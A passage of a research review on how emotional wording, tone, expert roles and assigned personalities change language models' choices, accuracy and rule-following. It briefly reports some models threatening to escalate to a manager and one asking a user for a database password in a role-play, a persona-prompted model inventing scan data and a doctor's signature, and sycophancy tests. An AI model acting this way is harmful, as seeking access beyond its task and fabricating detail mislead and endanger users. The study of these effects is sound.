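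The model rated the valence and arousal of its state after seeing the split and again after deciding, as in the manipulation check by Ho and colleagues. The scales here ran from −100 to +100. The rating prompt did not name any emotion, so the model could not simply act out a word such as "angry".

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in mid-2025 and compared them with 1,017 people. They created one agent per participant from each model, using a persona prompt with that person's age, gender and questionnaire scores. The questionnaires measured traits such as sensitivity to injustice and symptoms of depression. The resulting 4,068 agents are four models given different persona prompts, so they should not count as 4,068 independent subjects.

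All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. By contrast, the models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high through 20:10.

More unpleasant ratings went with more punishment, and in three of the four models this link was stronger than in people. In a second study, the models played the same rounds without the requests for ratings, to test whether reporting an emotion causes more punishment. This table sets the results side by side, with the last column calculated from the published regression coefficients:

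| | Correlation between valence and punishment | Influence of cost on punishment | Odds of punishing with rating requests, relative to odds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | −0.29 | 2 times |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | −0.23 | 2 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | −0.18 | 5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | −0.09 | 11 times |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −0.10 | +0.14 | 170 times |

The cost column comes from a statistical model that Liu and colleagues trained to predict each decision. A negative number means higher costs reduced punishment. By this measure, o3-mini was nearly as sensitive to cost as people were, while cost had little effect on DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the game than outrage.

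### Did emotion outweigh the payoff?

Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion outweighs cost in the models' choices, and they present the second study as causal evidence. That study did show that asking for emotion ratings increases punishment, but it varied whether the ratings were requested, not the emotion itself. Once a model has written a valence of −80 for a split, punishing the person responsible is more consistent with the preceding text, whether or not anything like an emotion produced the number. The request might also imply that feelings are supposed to matter.

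As a control, Liu and colleagues had one group of people answer simple maths questions on the same kind of grid that the others used to report their emotions. This did not change the group's punishment rate. The models had no such control, so an extra question of any kind might have had some effect on them.

The table gives another reason to doubt that the requests worked by bringing emotion into the decision. If they did, we would expect them to have the most effect on models whose decisions closely follow their ratings. Instead, the requests had less effect the stronger that correlation was. They had the least effect on o3-mini, which had the strongest correlation, and by far the most on GPT-3.5, which had the weakest. Reasoning models may already take emotion into account before anyone asks, in which case asking would add little. Four models are too few to settle the matter.

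The correlations have other possible explanations. They control for the cost of punishment but not for how unequal the split was, and a more unequal split could produce both a worse rating and more punishment. The personas could also produce both, because a model playing someone who scores high on sensitivity to injustice has reason to report displeasure and to punish, even if neither influences the other.

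A simple rule such as "punish any unequal split" could also explain the switch-like pattern without any emotion, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned such a rule. Players also had little reason to keep their points, which were worth 0.01 yuan each to the humans and nothing to a model. The experiment is good evidence that models will give up points to enforce fairness, but much weaker evidence that emotion makes them do it. A more direct test would be to change the rating after the model has written it, for example from −80 to +20, and check whether the decision changes.

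### Steered emotions in small models

The study by Lin and colleagues, which the previous section used to examine written reasoning, is mainly about social and strategic choices. The researchers used steering vectors rather than emotional prompts, and built them from short descriptions of real events that had made people feel emotions such as anger, fear or happiness. They then took situations from the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and invented workplaces, and turned each into one of seven games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game.

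Two short formulas define the measures from the previous section. For each item, let y₀ be the neutral answer, yₑ the answer under the emotion, R the range of possible answers, and d the direction in which human studies predict a change (+1 for up, −1 for down, 0 for no prediction). Then

size of shift = average of |yₑ − y₀| / R

agreement with people = average of d(yₑ − y₀) / R

Suppose a model can return between $0 and $10 to someone who trusted it and, based on human studies, we expect anger to lower the amount. Anger moves the model's answer from $4 to $2 in one scenario and from $4 to $6 in another. Both shifts are 20% of the range, so their average size is 20%. Only the first is in the expected direction, so the agreement scores are +20% and −20%, which average to zero. A model can therefore be highly sensitive to an emotion without reacting as people do.

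The results were close to this example. With written reasoning, the emotion vectors moved the answers by 13% to 39% of the range, depending on the model, while average agreement with people was between −0.4% and 7.1%. Random vectors moved the answers slightly more than the emotion vectors did in all 23 models, not just Qwen3-4B. But agreement for the random vectors stayed below 1%, so in some models the emotion vectors did move the answers slightly in the direction seen in people.

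Most of that shift came from a single role. Zamba2-2.7B moved in the human direction by about a third of the range as an ultimatum responder, but by less than 3% in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits what Tak and colleagues suggested, that models may have learned the published findings on the ultimatum game, although the scenarios here were disguised as games of strategy or workplace disputes.

It is also uncertain how well the steering produced each emotion. In a separate check on Qwen2.5 models, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time and had the model pick its emotion from a list. At a strength of 1, the anger vector made "anger" the most probable answer in 20 of 88 layers, but the fear vector never did the same for "fear". The main experiment steered a third of the layers at once, which should have more effect, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a list can miss an emotion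 that is obvious in free text. Still, a weak result for "fear" in these games could mean that the model was not in a fearful state.

### Words and actions

Onen's bachelor's thesis, *Can Emotional Profiles Help Language Models Predict Value-Aligned Actions* (2026), compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose in 616 everyday dilemmas. Onen asked three models to imagine an unrelated emotional scene, then either rate how much they endorsed a value or pick one of six actions. The scenes led Llama-3.3-70B to choose less forceful actions but left its stated values largely unchanged. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they strengthened the stated values but barely changed the actions. However, the models were asked to pick the action that best fitted the value, so the task measured a judgment about behaviour more than a decision to act.

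An experiment from July 2026 tested 18 current commercial models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a more natural setting, over 5,120 conversations. Each model played a data scientist at a lumber company who had to finish a sales report by 5 p.m. or receive a poor performance rating. Only the user had the figures. Following a fixed script, the user put the model off all day and announced at 4:45 that the work would not get done. In the basic version, the models' tone hardly changed and remained friendly or neutral.

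The researcher then added an instruction to the system prompt that gave the user's name as Mike and told the model to call him Michael if it was upset with him and Mikey if it was happy. The user's script stayed the same, but many models now sounded frustrated, and some threatened to go to a manager. Google's models reacted most strongly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro told the user it was "incredibly upset". Anthropic's models became firmer but stayed calm. Most of OpenAI's models stayed accommodating but became more formal.

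A model can follow the naming rule without sounding upset, so the name alone would have been a poor measure of tone. A third of the messages that used "Michael" sounded neutral in the researcher's blind ratings. To measure tone, the researcher removed the names from the messages and trained a classifier on the remaining text. The classifier ranked messages that the researcher had rated as upset above neutral ones about 92% of the time.

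The source of the word "upset" also mattered. When the naming rule came from a tool that looked up the user's name, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly kept to "Mike" and a calm tone. The tone changed most when the user mentioned the names in a story about getting into trouble. That story was emotional, so the word alone may not explain the effect. Once the user supplied the figures, nearly every model went back to a friendly name almost every time.

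This suggests that the instruction gave the models permission to express frustration, or a cue to perform it, and that the situation determined when they did. Testing a neutral naming rule, such as calling the user Michael after 4 p.m., would show whether the effect depends on the idea of being upset. The experiment also used only one job and one script.

The evidence for changed actions is weaker. The models could only send messages and, in one version, look up a name, so they had no way to carry out a threat to involve a manager. The closest to a change in behaviour was that Gemini 3.5 Flash asked the user for the database login, a new and unsafe way of getting the data, in about 6.6% of its conversations. The rate was close to zero for every other model. OpenAI's models asked for access without asking for a password, and Claude suggested that a colleague could send the figures. To test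 whether an "upset" model would do more than complain, an experiment would have to give it a way to act, such as an email account with the manager's address in it.

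## Emotional wording, expert roles and the accuracy of answers

Most of the gambles and games in the last two sections had no right answer, so a model prompted with fear or anger was free to act on that emotion. A correct answer is the simplest kind of competing objective. 15% of 80 is 12 whether the user is cheerful or furious and whether the model is playing a mathematician or a pirate. Code that has to pass a test is similar. If a prompt changes the score on such tasks, it has changed how well the model performs rather than its willingness to take risks.

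### The claims of 2023

Li and colleagues reported relative gains of 8% and 115% from emotional appeals, a method they called EmotionPrompt. A score that rises from 4% to 8.6% has gained 115%, but only 4.6 percentage points. On a scale that ends at 100%, a score can rise by 115% only if it starts below 47%, which suggests that the models of 2023 did badly on the tasks behind the larger figure. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly can gain at most 5 percentage points from any appeal.

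### Emotional statements on six benchmarks

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested prompts in which users state their own emotions instead of making appeals. GPT-4o wrote six short opening sentences for each question, one each for happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. One example was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!"

The experiments used six benchmarks: school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA), difficult reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), commonsense questions (OpenBookQA) and questions about social situations (SocialIQA). The main models were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

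Most of the changes in accuracy were close to zero. The figures for the maths problems, which include a fourth model, show how small they were:

| Model | No emotional sentence | With an emotional sentence first | With the question itself reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 94.6% to 95.4% | 88.4% to 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 92.9% to 94.9% | 87.0% to 92.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.6% to 95.1% | 87.2% to 93.3% |
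| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.7% to 94.2% | 86.7% to 92.7% |

The ranges cover the six emotions. The largest drop from an added sentence was 1.8 points, for GPT-OSS with anger. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the question also made little difference. Rewording the question lowered scores more, by up to 7.8 points. All four models did worst on the "surprise" rewordings, which suggests that some of those rewordings made the problems harder to understand.

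On the medical questions, stronger emotional wording changed accuracy only slightly, and not always downwards. Zhao and colleagues compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other emotions. They also had four graduate students write emotional sentences, in case GPT-4o's were unconvincing. On 219 medical questions, Qwen3-14B scored about the same with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's.

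The main exception was the social questions, where the effects were visibly larger, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues think emotional context interacts with questions that already require reasoning about people's intentions and feelings. For example, a model might treat "I'm absolutely furious" as a clue when asked how Alex feels after Robin forgets a birthday, but the phrase is irrelevant to a question about the price of eggs.

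Some smaller models react more strongly. Gozzi and Fallucchi (2025), in *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction*, tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The average score was 58.1% with joyful prompts, 56.4% with flat ones, 56.0% with angry ones and 53.6% with fearful ones.

The 4.5-point gap between joy and fear comes mostly from three of the five models. It is less than 1 point in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, but 11 points in Llama 3.2, the smallest model. On one test with two possible answers, Llama 3.2 scored 72% with the flat prompt and 21% with the fearful one. Guessing would score about 50%, so fear can't simply have made the model worse at the task. More likely, the model stopped giving answers in the form the scoring program searched for.

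### How a small average can hide large effects

Gains and losses offset each other in an average score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with a neutral prompt. With a sad sentence added, it correctly answers 10 of the 20 questions it had missed, but misses 11 of the 80 it had answered correctly. Its score falls by only 1 point, to 79, but for 21 of the questions, whether a user gets a correct answer depends on the added sentence.

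In this example, a perfect chooser that knew which prompt to use for each question would score 90. Zhao and colleagues built a chooser of this kind, EmotionRL, which picks one of the six emotions for each question. To train it, they ran every training question with all six emotions and recorded a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then turned the six rewards into target weights. With the settings they used, the weight for emotion k is

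w_k = e^(r_k) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_6))

If only the sad sentence leads to a correct answer, sadness gets a weight of 2.72/7.72, or 35%, and each of the other five emotions gets 13%. If all six answers are right, or all six are wrong, each emotion gets 17%. A small neural network learns to predict these weights from a numerical summary of the question's meaning. For a new question, the system uses the emotion with the highest predicted weight, and the language model answers once.

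On the five benchmarks with training data, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions, and often better. This is a fairly easy test, because a chooser that always picked the best emotion for a benchmark would also beat the average, without learning anything about individual questions. A harder test would compare EmotionRL with the best single emotion for each benchmark. Another useful test would train the same chooser on six unemotional sentences, such as remarks about the weather. If that worked equally well, the gains would come from having several wordings to choose from rather than from emotion.

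### Two questions out of fifty

The widely reported *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) seemed to show that rudeness makes a model more accurate. It tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions on maths, science and history, each worded in five tones. Very polite prompts began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and very rude ones with phrases such as "Hey gofer, figure this out." Average accuracy over ten runs rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral ones and 84.8% for very rude ones.

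GPT-4o answered an average of 40.4 of the 50 questions correctly in the very polite version and 42.4 in the very rude one, a difference of two questions, or 4 percentage points.

Dobariya and Kumar compared the scores from the ten runs and found the difference highly significant. Because every run used the same 50 questions, this test can show that the gap isn't due to randomness in the model's text generation, but not that it would appear on other questions. In the simplest case, tone changes the outcome on two questions, both in favour of rudeness. If rudeness were equally likely to help or hurt on any given question, two changes would still point the same way half the time. More runs on the same questions would not help rule out this kind of coincidence, but adding several hundred new questions would.

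The result also went against an earlier study in English, Chinese and Japanese. According to *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), that study found that rude prompts generally lowered accuracy and that the best level of politeness depended on the language.

The same researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the test. For *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the 50 questions on GPT-4o again in February 2026, with ten new runs. Very polite prompts scored 82.2% and very rude ones 82.6%, a gap of a fifth of a question. Neutral prompts were now the worst, at 80.4%. Very polite prompts had done significantly worse than neutral ones in the first study but did significantly better in the second, which shows how little the usual test of statistical significance protects against conclusions drawn from so few questions. The papers don't explain the reversal, though OpenAI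 may have changed the model between the two studies.

### Tone on a larger set of questions

The 2026 study also used 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 school and professional subjects, and added flattering and threatening prompts. Accuracy varied by only 1 to 2 points across the seven tones for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but far more for two cheaper models. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with neutral prompts and 71.2% with threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 73.0% with polite prompts and 60.5% with flattery.

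Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) used the same benchmark and models but told the models to reason step by step before answering. Accuracy across tones now varied by 0.8 points for GPT-5-nano and 3.0 points for Flash Lite, and both models scored higher overall. Step-by-step reasoning probably reduced the effect of tone on the answers, but the opening sentences had also changed, so the comparison is not exact.

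The July study was mainly about answer length, because companies charge for each token a model generates. Length varied much more than accuracy. In Flash Lite, the average answer was 1,222 tokens after a neutral prompt and 2,195 after a polite one, which is 80% longer. Kumar and Dobariya report this as a variation of 44.3% because they divide the difference by the longer average. In the other three models, the longest average was 15% to 30% above the shortest.

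Tone probably doesn't explain all of this, because the prompts also contained different instructions. The rude prompt included the words "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the neutral one included a request for "the single letter" of the correct option, so both called for a short answer. The polite prompt included an instruction to evaluate the question "carefully". A fair test of rudeness would use a prompt that insults the model without telling it how much to write.

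Kumar said in November 2026 that rude and threatening language produces shorter answers, while politeness and flattery produce longer ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*). That holds for three of the models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its longest answers after the threat.

The July study also contains a real case in which the average understates how many results changed. Flash Lite answered 17 fewer of the 570 questions correctly with the rude prompt than with the neutral one, a drop of 3 percentage points. With the rude prompt, it got 25 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with the neutral prompt, so it must have gotten 8 others right that it had previously missed. That makes 33 changed results, about twice the net loss. Flash Lite gave identical results in all ten runs, so random variation between runs cannot explain the changes.

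One of the lost questions was about the range of an object launched from a moving truck. With the rude prompt, the model applied the textbook rule that a 45-degree angle gives the longest range, dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant and gave a wrong answer in 435 tokens. With the neutral prompt, it derived the range from scratch in 10,358 tokens and got it right.

### Expert roles on questions with a right answer

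Telling a model that it is an expert seems more promising than insulting it, since the role is at least related to the task. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles on nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The 27 tasks covered maths, reasoning and factual knowledge, with more than 21,000 questions.

Some expert roles stayed the same for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". A separate model tailored the rest to each question at three levels of detail, for example an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation. The roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results, as tailored roles never significantly lowered its accuracy and those at the middle level of detail raised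 it in 37% of tasks. The worst results came from giving Gemma-2-27B the most specialised roles, which lowered its accuracy in 22% of tasks and raised it in half as many.

The benefits were small on average. Each step up in specialisation added about 0.8 points, and each step closer to the question's subject added 0.2. In many tasks, expert roles from an unrelated field did as well as those from the right one, which is odd if the role works by drawing out specialist knowledge.

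A tailored role may also help simply by identifying the topic. "You are an expert in elastic collisions" indicates which part of physics the question is about. One sample role described an expert at applying information from a passage even when it contradicts prior knowledge, which is practically an instruction for one of the 27 tasks, where the passages contain deliberately altered facts. Testing the same hint without the role ("This question is about elastic collisions") would show whether the role itself contributes.

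To test whether models ignore details irrelevant to the task, as they should, Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave them one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, as in "Your favorite color is green." These details had a significant effect, usually harmful, in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

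These figures describe the worst name or colour for each task, so they overstate the problem for a typical one. If names shifted accuracy purely at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the worst of twelve would on average be 1.6 points below the score without a name. But selection doesn't explain the whole drop, because names and colours also lowered accuracy on average in a separate analysis of all of them together.

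Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the two largest, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The extra instructions tended to make results worse for the smaller models.

### Expert roles in open-ended answers

People often assign an expert role when they ask for advice or a document, tasks with no single correct answer to check against. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They compared no role, a general expert role and two methods of choosing from a library of 38 detailed roles. The first method picked the role whose text was closest in meaning to the question, based on numerical representations of both. The second used the same measure to make a shortlist, then had another model, Gemini Flash, choose from it.

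Claude Haiku 4.5 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which prompt had produced it. The average rating was 4.39 with no role and 4.38 with the better selection method. With the selected role, however, the rating for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and the rating for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, while accuracy hardly changed.

The selected role scored slightly higher (4.40 against 4.38) when the user wanted advice, for example about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, but lower (4.32 against 4.44) when the user wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. Someone with chest pain may benefit from a doctor's caution and detail, but the same style can make a simple explanation harder to follow. Answers were still less clear even when the role was more suitable.

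In November 2026, Ji, Lee and colleagues reported a more serious drawback in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and made a copy of each request without the role. They added the same one to three formal rules to both versions, such as a word limit, a required ending or a ban on commas. A program checked whether the model had followed all the rules, and a large Qwen model rated the other qualities from 1 to 5 against a checklist. "Procedural fidelity" means that a plan, table or piece of code is complete and usable.

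| Model | Change in expert depth | Change in procedural fidelity | Answers that followed every rule, without and with the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | 77% → 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.92 | +0.63 | 80% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.98 | +0.63 | 80% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | 85% → 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | 78% → 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | 89% → 60% |
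| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | 89% → 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 75% → 58% |

Rule-following fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. Depth and procedural fidelity both rose in seven of them, though Llama's gain in depth was too small to be significant. Neither rose in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The loss is the firmer result because, unlike the gain in depth, it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. When Ji and colleagues had four models rate the same 200 pairs of answers, the gain in depth ranged from 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four sets of ratings showed a gain of about half a point in procedural fidelity. They differed on whether the role made the answers more or less factually correct, so the study gives no good reason to expect that an expert role will reduce errors.

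### How one prompt can do both

One request in the study was for a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds mentions of a "13th month salary" in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model replied with only the pattern and passed. When the user asked it to act as an analyst, it introduced the pattern, explained its parts and added a usage note. The explanation contained four commas, so the answer failed. The model mentioned the ban on commas in its note but had applied it only to the pattern.

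A role carries unwritten expectations, for example that analysts will explain their work and doctors will mention exceptions and risks. Meeting these expectations makes an answer deeper and more complete, but it can conflict with rules about what the answer may contain. Compliance fell most for rules that apply throughout the text, such as length limits and required or forbidden words. It fell less for rules about outer form, such as adding a title.

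The extra length explains only part of these effects. When Ji and colleagues compared only answers of similar length from the Qwen models, the gain in depth fell by about half and the gain in procedural fidelity fell by two-thirds. The loss in rule-following barely changed after they adjusted for length. The role therefore seems to make the model give less weight to the rules, in addition to making it write longer answers with more chances to break them.

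The same habits can produce invented detail. A user asked for a long, professional case study of a patient, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images did not exist. When given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote a detailed report with exact measurements from scans, a journal reference and the signature of a hospital doctor, none of which came from the user. Its ratings for depth and procedural fidelity rose from 1 to 5, while its rating for avoiding unsupported claims fell from 5 to 2.6. Across the whole study, the rating for avoiding unsupported claims fell only slightly, and in the Qwen models the fall disappeared after an adjustment for length, which suggests that longer answers give a model more chances to make something up.

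## Assigned personalities: what models say about themselves and what they choose

A personality trait such as agreeableness is less specific than an expert role, which names a skill the task might need. Assigning a trait may affect the model's decisions, or it may affect only how the model describes itself when asked.

### The Big Five and trait prompts

The Big Five model describes personality using five scales. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for new ideas, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation, and neuroticism covers a tendency to worry. To measure these traits, psychologists ask people to rate statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some statements describe the opposite end of a scale, so psychologists reverse those scores, and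 a 2 becomes a 4. A person who gives "talkative" a 5 and "reserved" a 2 therefore has an average extraversion score of 4.5.

Researchers write a trait prompt by choosing words that should produce the desired level of the trait. They describe the trait with adjectives, such as "kind, trusting and cooperative" for high agreeableness or "cold, suspicious and quarrelsome" for low, and adjust the level with intensity words. For example, "a bit trusting", "very trusting" and "extremely trusting" describe increasingly agreeable people.

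The prompt and the questionnaire share much of their vocabulary, so a model can score high on an assigned trait by doing little more than copying the prompt's wording. Only a separate task can show whether the trait affects the model's choices.

### Traits that appear in questionnaires but hardly in choices

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 chat models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before assigning any trait personas, it compared each model's questionnaire answers with its behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

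They then assigned two personas, each written in three ways: one agreeable and one high in self-regulation, or self-control in the pursuit of goals. For the agreeable persona, they measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with an opposing opinion from the user, and they recorded whether it changed its answer to agree. For the self-regulation persona, they measured risk-taking with the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, and good cards earn points while bad ones lose them. In people, agreeableness tends to go with conformity, and self-regulation with less risk-taking.

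Han and colleagues calculated how well each score predicts whether the model had a persona. Their regression gives each score a coefficient β, and when the score rises by one standard deviation, the odds that the model had the persona are multiplied by e^β. In one comparison, β was 3.95 for agreeableness on the questionnaire, which multiplies the odds by 52, and 0.03 for sycophancy, which raises the odds by 3%.

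| Persona | β for the matching questionnaire score | β for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

These coefficients measure how easy the persona is to detect, not how much it changed the answers. The highest value for sycophancy was statistically significant and corresponds to a 38% increase in the odds, so the agreeable persona probably had a small effect when written in one of the three ways.

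The choice of tasks may also have made the personas look less effective than they are. Han and colleagues picked these two tasks because they had produced the most counterintuitive patterns in the first part of the study, so other tasks might show stronger effects. Neither persona specifies the behaviour that its task measures, either. An agreeable person can sympathise with a user and still hold a different moral view, and a self-controlled player may turn over many cards if the odds are good.

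### Asking about a specific behaviour

Many of the same researchers returned to the problem in June 2026 with *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They point out that Big Five scores predict single acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so at 0.20 the scores explain 4% of the variance in those acts.

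Questions based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour predict behaviour better, with a correlation of about 0.47 in people, or 22% of the variance. According to the theory, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, the expectations of others and their sense of control. The questions therefore ask about a specific act, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it is cautious in general.

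Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on four tasks. Each model answered the questions and did the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones, and no instruction told it to be consistent. These are the average correlations between answers and behaviour:

| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (how reliable the model's stated confidence is) | +0.67 | +0.53 |
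| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias (pairing social groups with good or bad words) | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five answers predicted almost nothing. Their best correlations on honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking were 0.06 to 0.07, even within one conversation.

The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that a model made more stereotyped pairings when it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal, because similar ones occur in people who try to suppress a bias. Still, a developer who relied on the model's stated intention would draw the wrong conclusion about its implicit bias.

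### How a shared conversation can create consistency

The sycophancy correlation collapses because models tended to adopt the policy they had just evaluated, although nobody had asked them to. Each set of questions asks the model to evaluate a policy, such as a loss-averse or a gain-seeking way of playing the card game.

Suppose a model is asked about standing firm against a user in half of the runs and about deferring to one in the other half, and it approves of whichever policy it reads. If the dilemma follows in the same conversation, the model stands firm in the runs that mentioned standing firm and defers in the rest, so its behaviour always matches its answers. If the dilemma comes in a new conversation, no policy precedes it and the model behaves the same way in every run, so its behaviour no longer correlates with its answers.

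The data fit this explanation. Answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two set-ups, correlating at 0.59, but sycophantic behaviour correlated at −0.02, so moving the questions changed what the models did. Implicitly biased behaviour correlated at 0.98, which suggests that training had already largely determined it.

With all tasks pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Yet in *The Personality Illusion*, that model had been the only one to match the human pattern significantly better than chance.

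Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 varied character descriptions to see whether a clear identity would restore the link. The characters made the models' self-reports steadier between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. However, the correlation for sycophancy across separate conversations rose only to 0.09, and for honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

This is weaker evidence against personas affecting behaviour than it may seem. A persona could change a model's behaviour a great deal and still leave the correlation at zero, if the changes did not match the model's answers about itself. Comparing the choices a model makes with different personas is a more direct test.

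### Dividing money in character

Phelps and Russell made that comparison with three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023. They wrote three texts for each kind of persona, including a "selfless philanthropist" for altruism and a "ruthless equities trader" for competitiveness. The control texts were "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" and a blank. Cooperation ran from 0 to 1 in both games, and the prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds:

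| Persona | Dictator game | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The personas strongly shifted the choices in the expected direction. But the instructions also required decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier", so the experiment shows that GPT-3.5 could translate a role into moves, but not whether it would have done so without being asked. The gap between the most and least cooperative personas was smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner's moves also influenced the model. The last version of GPT-3.5 tested stayed closest to the altruistic role, cooperating at least 75% of the time even with a partner who always defected.

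Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) judged personas less favourably in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper dated December 2025. The paper covers open models, most with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In its version of the dictator game, the other player can refuse an offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Without a persona, most models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing.

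The personas were 60 profiles from a synthetic dataset that resembles the US population. One of them is Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. The profile also gives her education, marital status and city, but it doesn't mention how she would divide a pot of $510. Cook and colleagues collected about 25,000 offers per model and calculated how much of the variation the personas explained:

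| Model | Share of variation in offers explained |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 64.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.6% |
| Phi-4 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 3.6% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 2.5% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 1.1% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.9% |

The 69% figure that the paper's text gives for Gemma 3 probably overstates the influence of the profiles, because the calculation also includes whether the profile appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message. This placement alone changed Gemma's offers by 18.5% of the pot.

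In the other models, a profile mostly changed how the model explained its offer. When Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant, it offered 45% and cited professional values and a balance of risks and benefits. But these figures capture only differences between profiles, so if all 60 profiles had raised a model's offers by the same amount, the profiles would have explained none of the variation.

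### Changing the story or the activations

Other changes had larger effects. Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer a buyer a discount but gets the full price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs have the same structure, and the trader earns the most by offering no discount. Both Llama 4 models offered none, although Llama 4 Scout had often offered about half in the original game. The new story removes the social meaning of an even split, since people don't expect a currency trader to share with a buyer out of fairness.

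The model's role in the game also affected its offers. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6% of the pot when asked to advise "Player A", but about 51% when asked to take the role of Player A. The instruction to take the role is itself a minimal persona, and it changed the offer more than a page of biography did.

To steer activations, the researchers built a vector from pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". Adding the vector moved offers towards zero or half, depending on the vector's sign. Gemma 3 made fair offers only when the steering was extremely strong.

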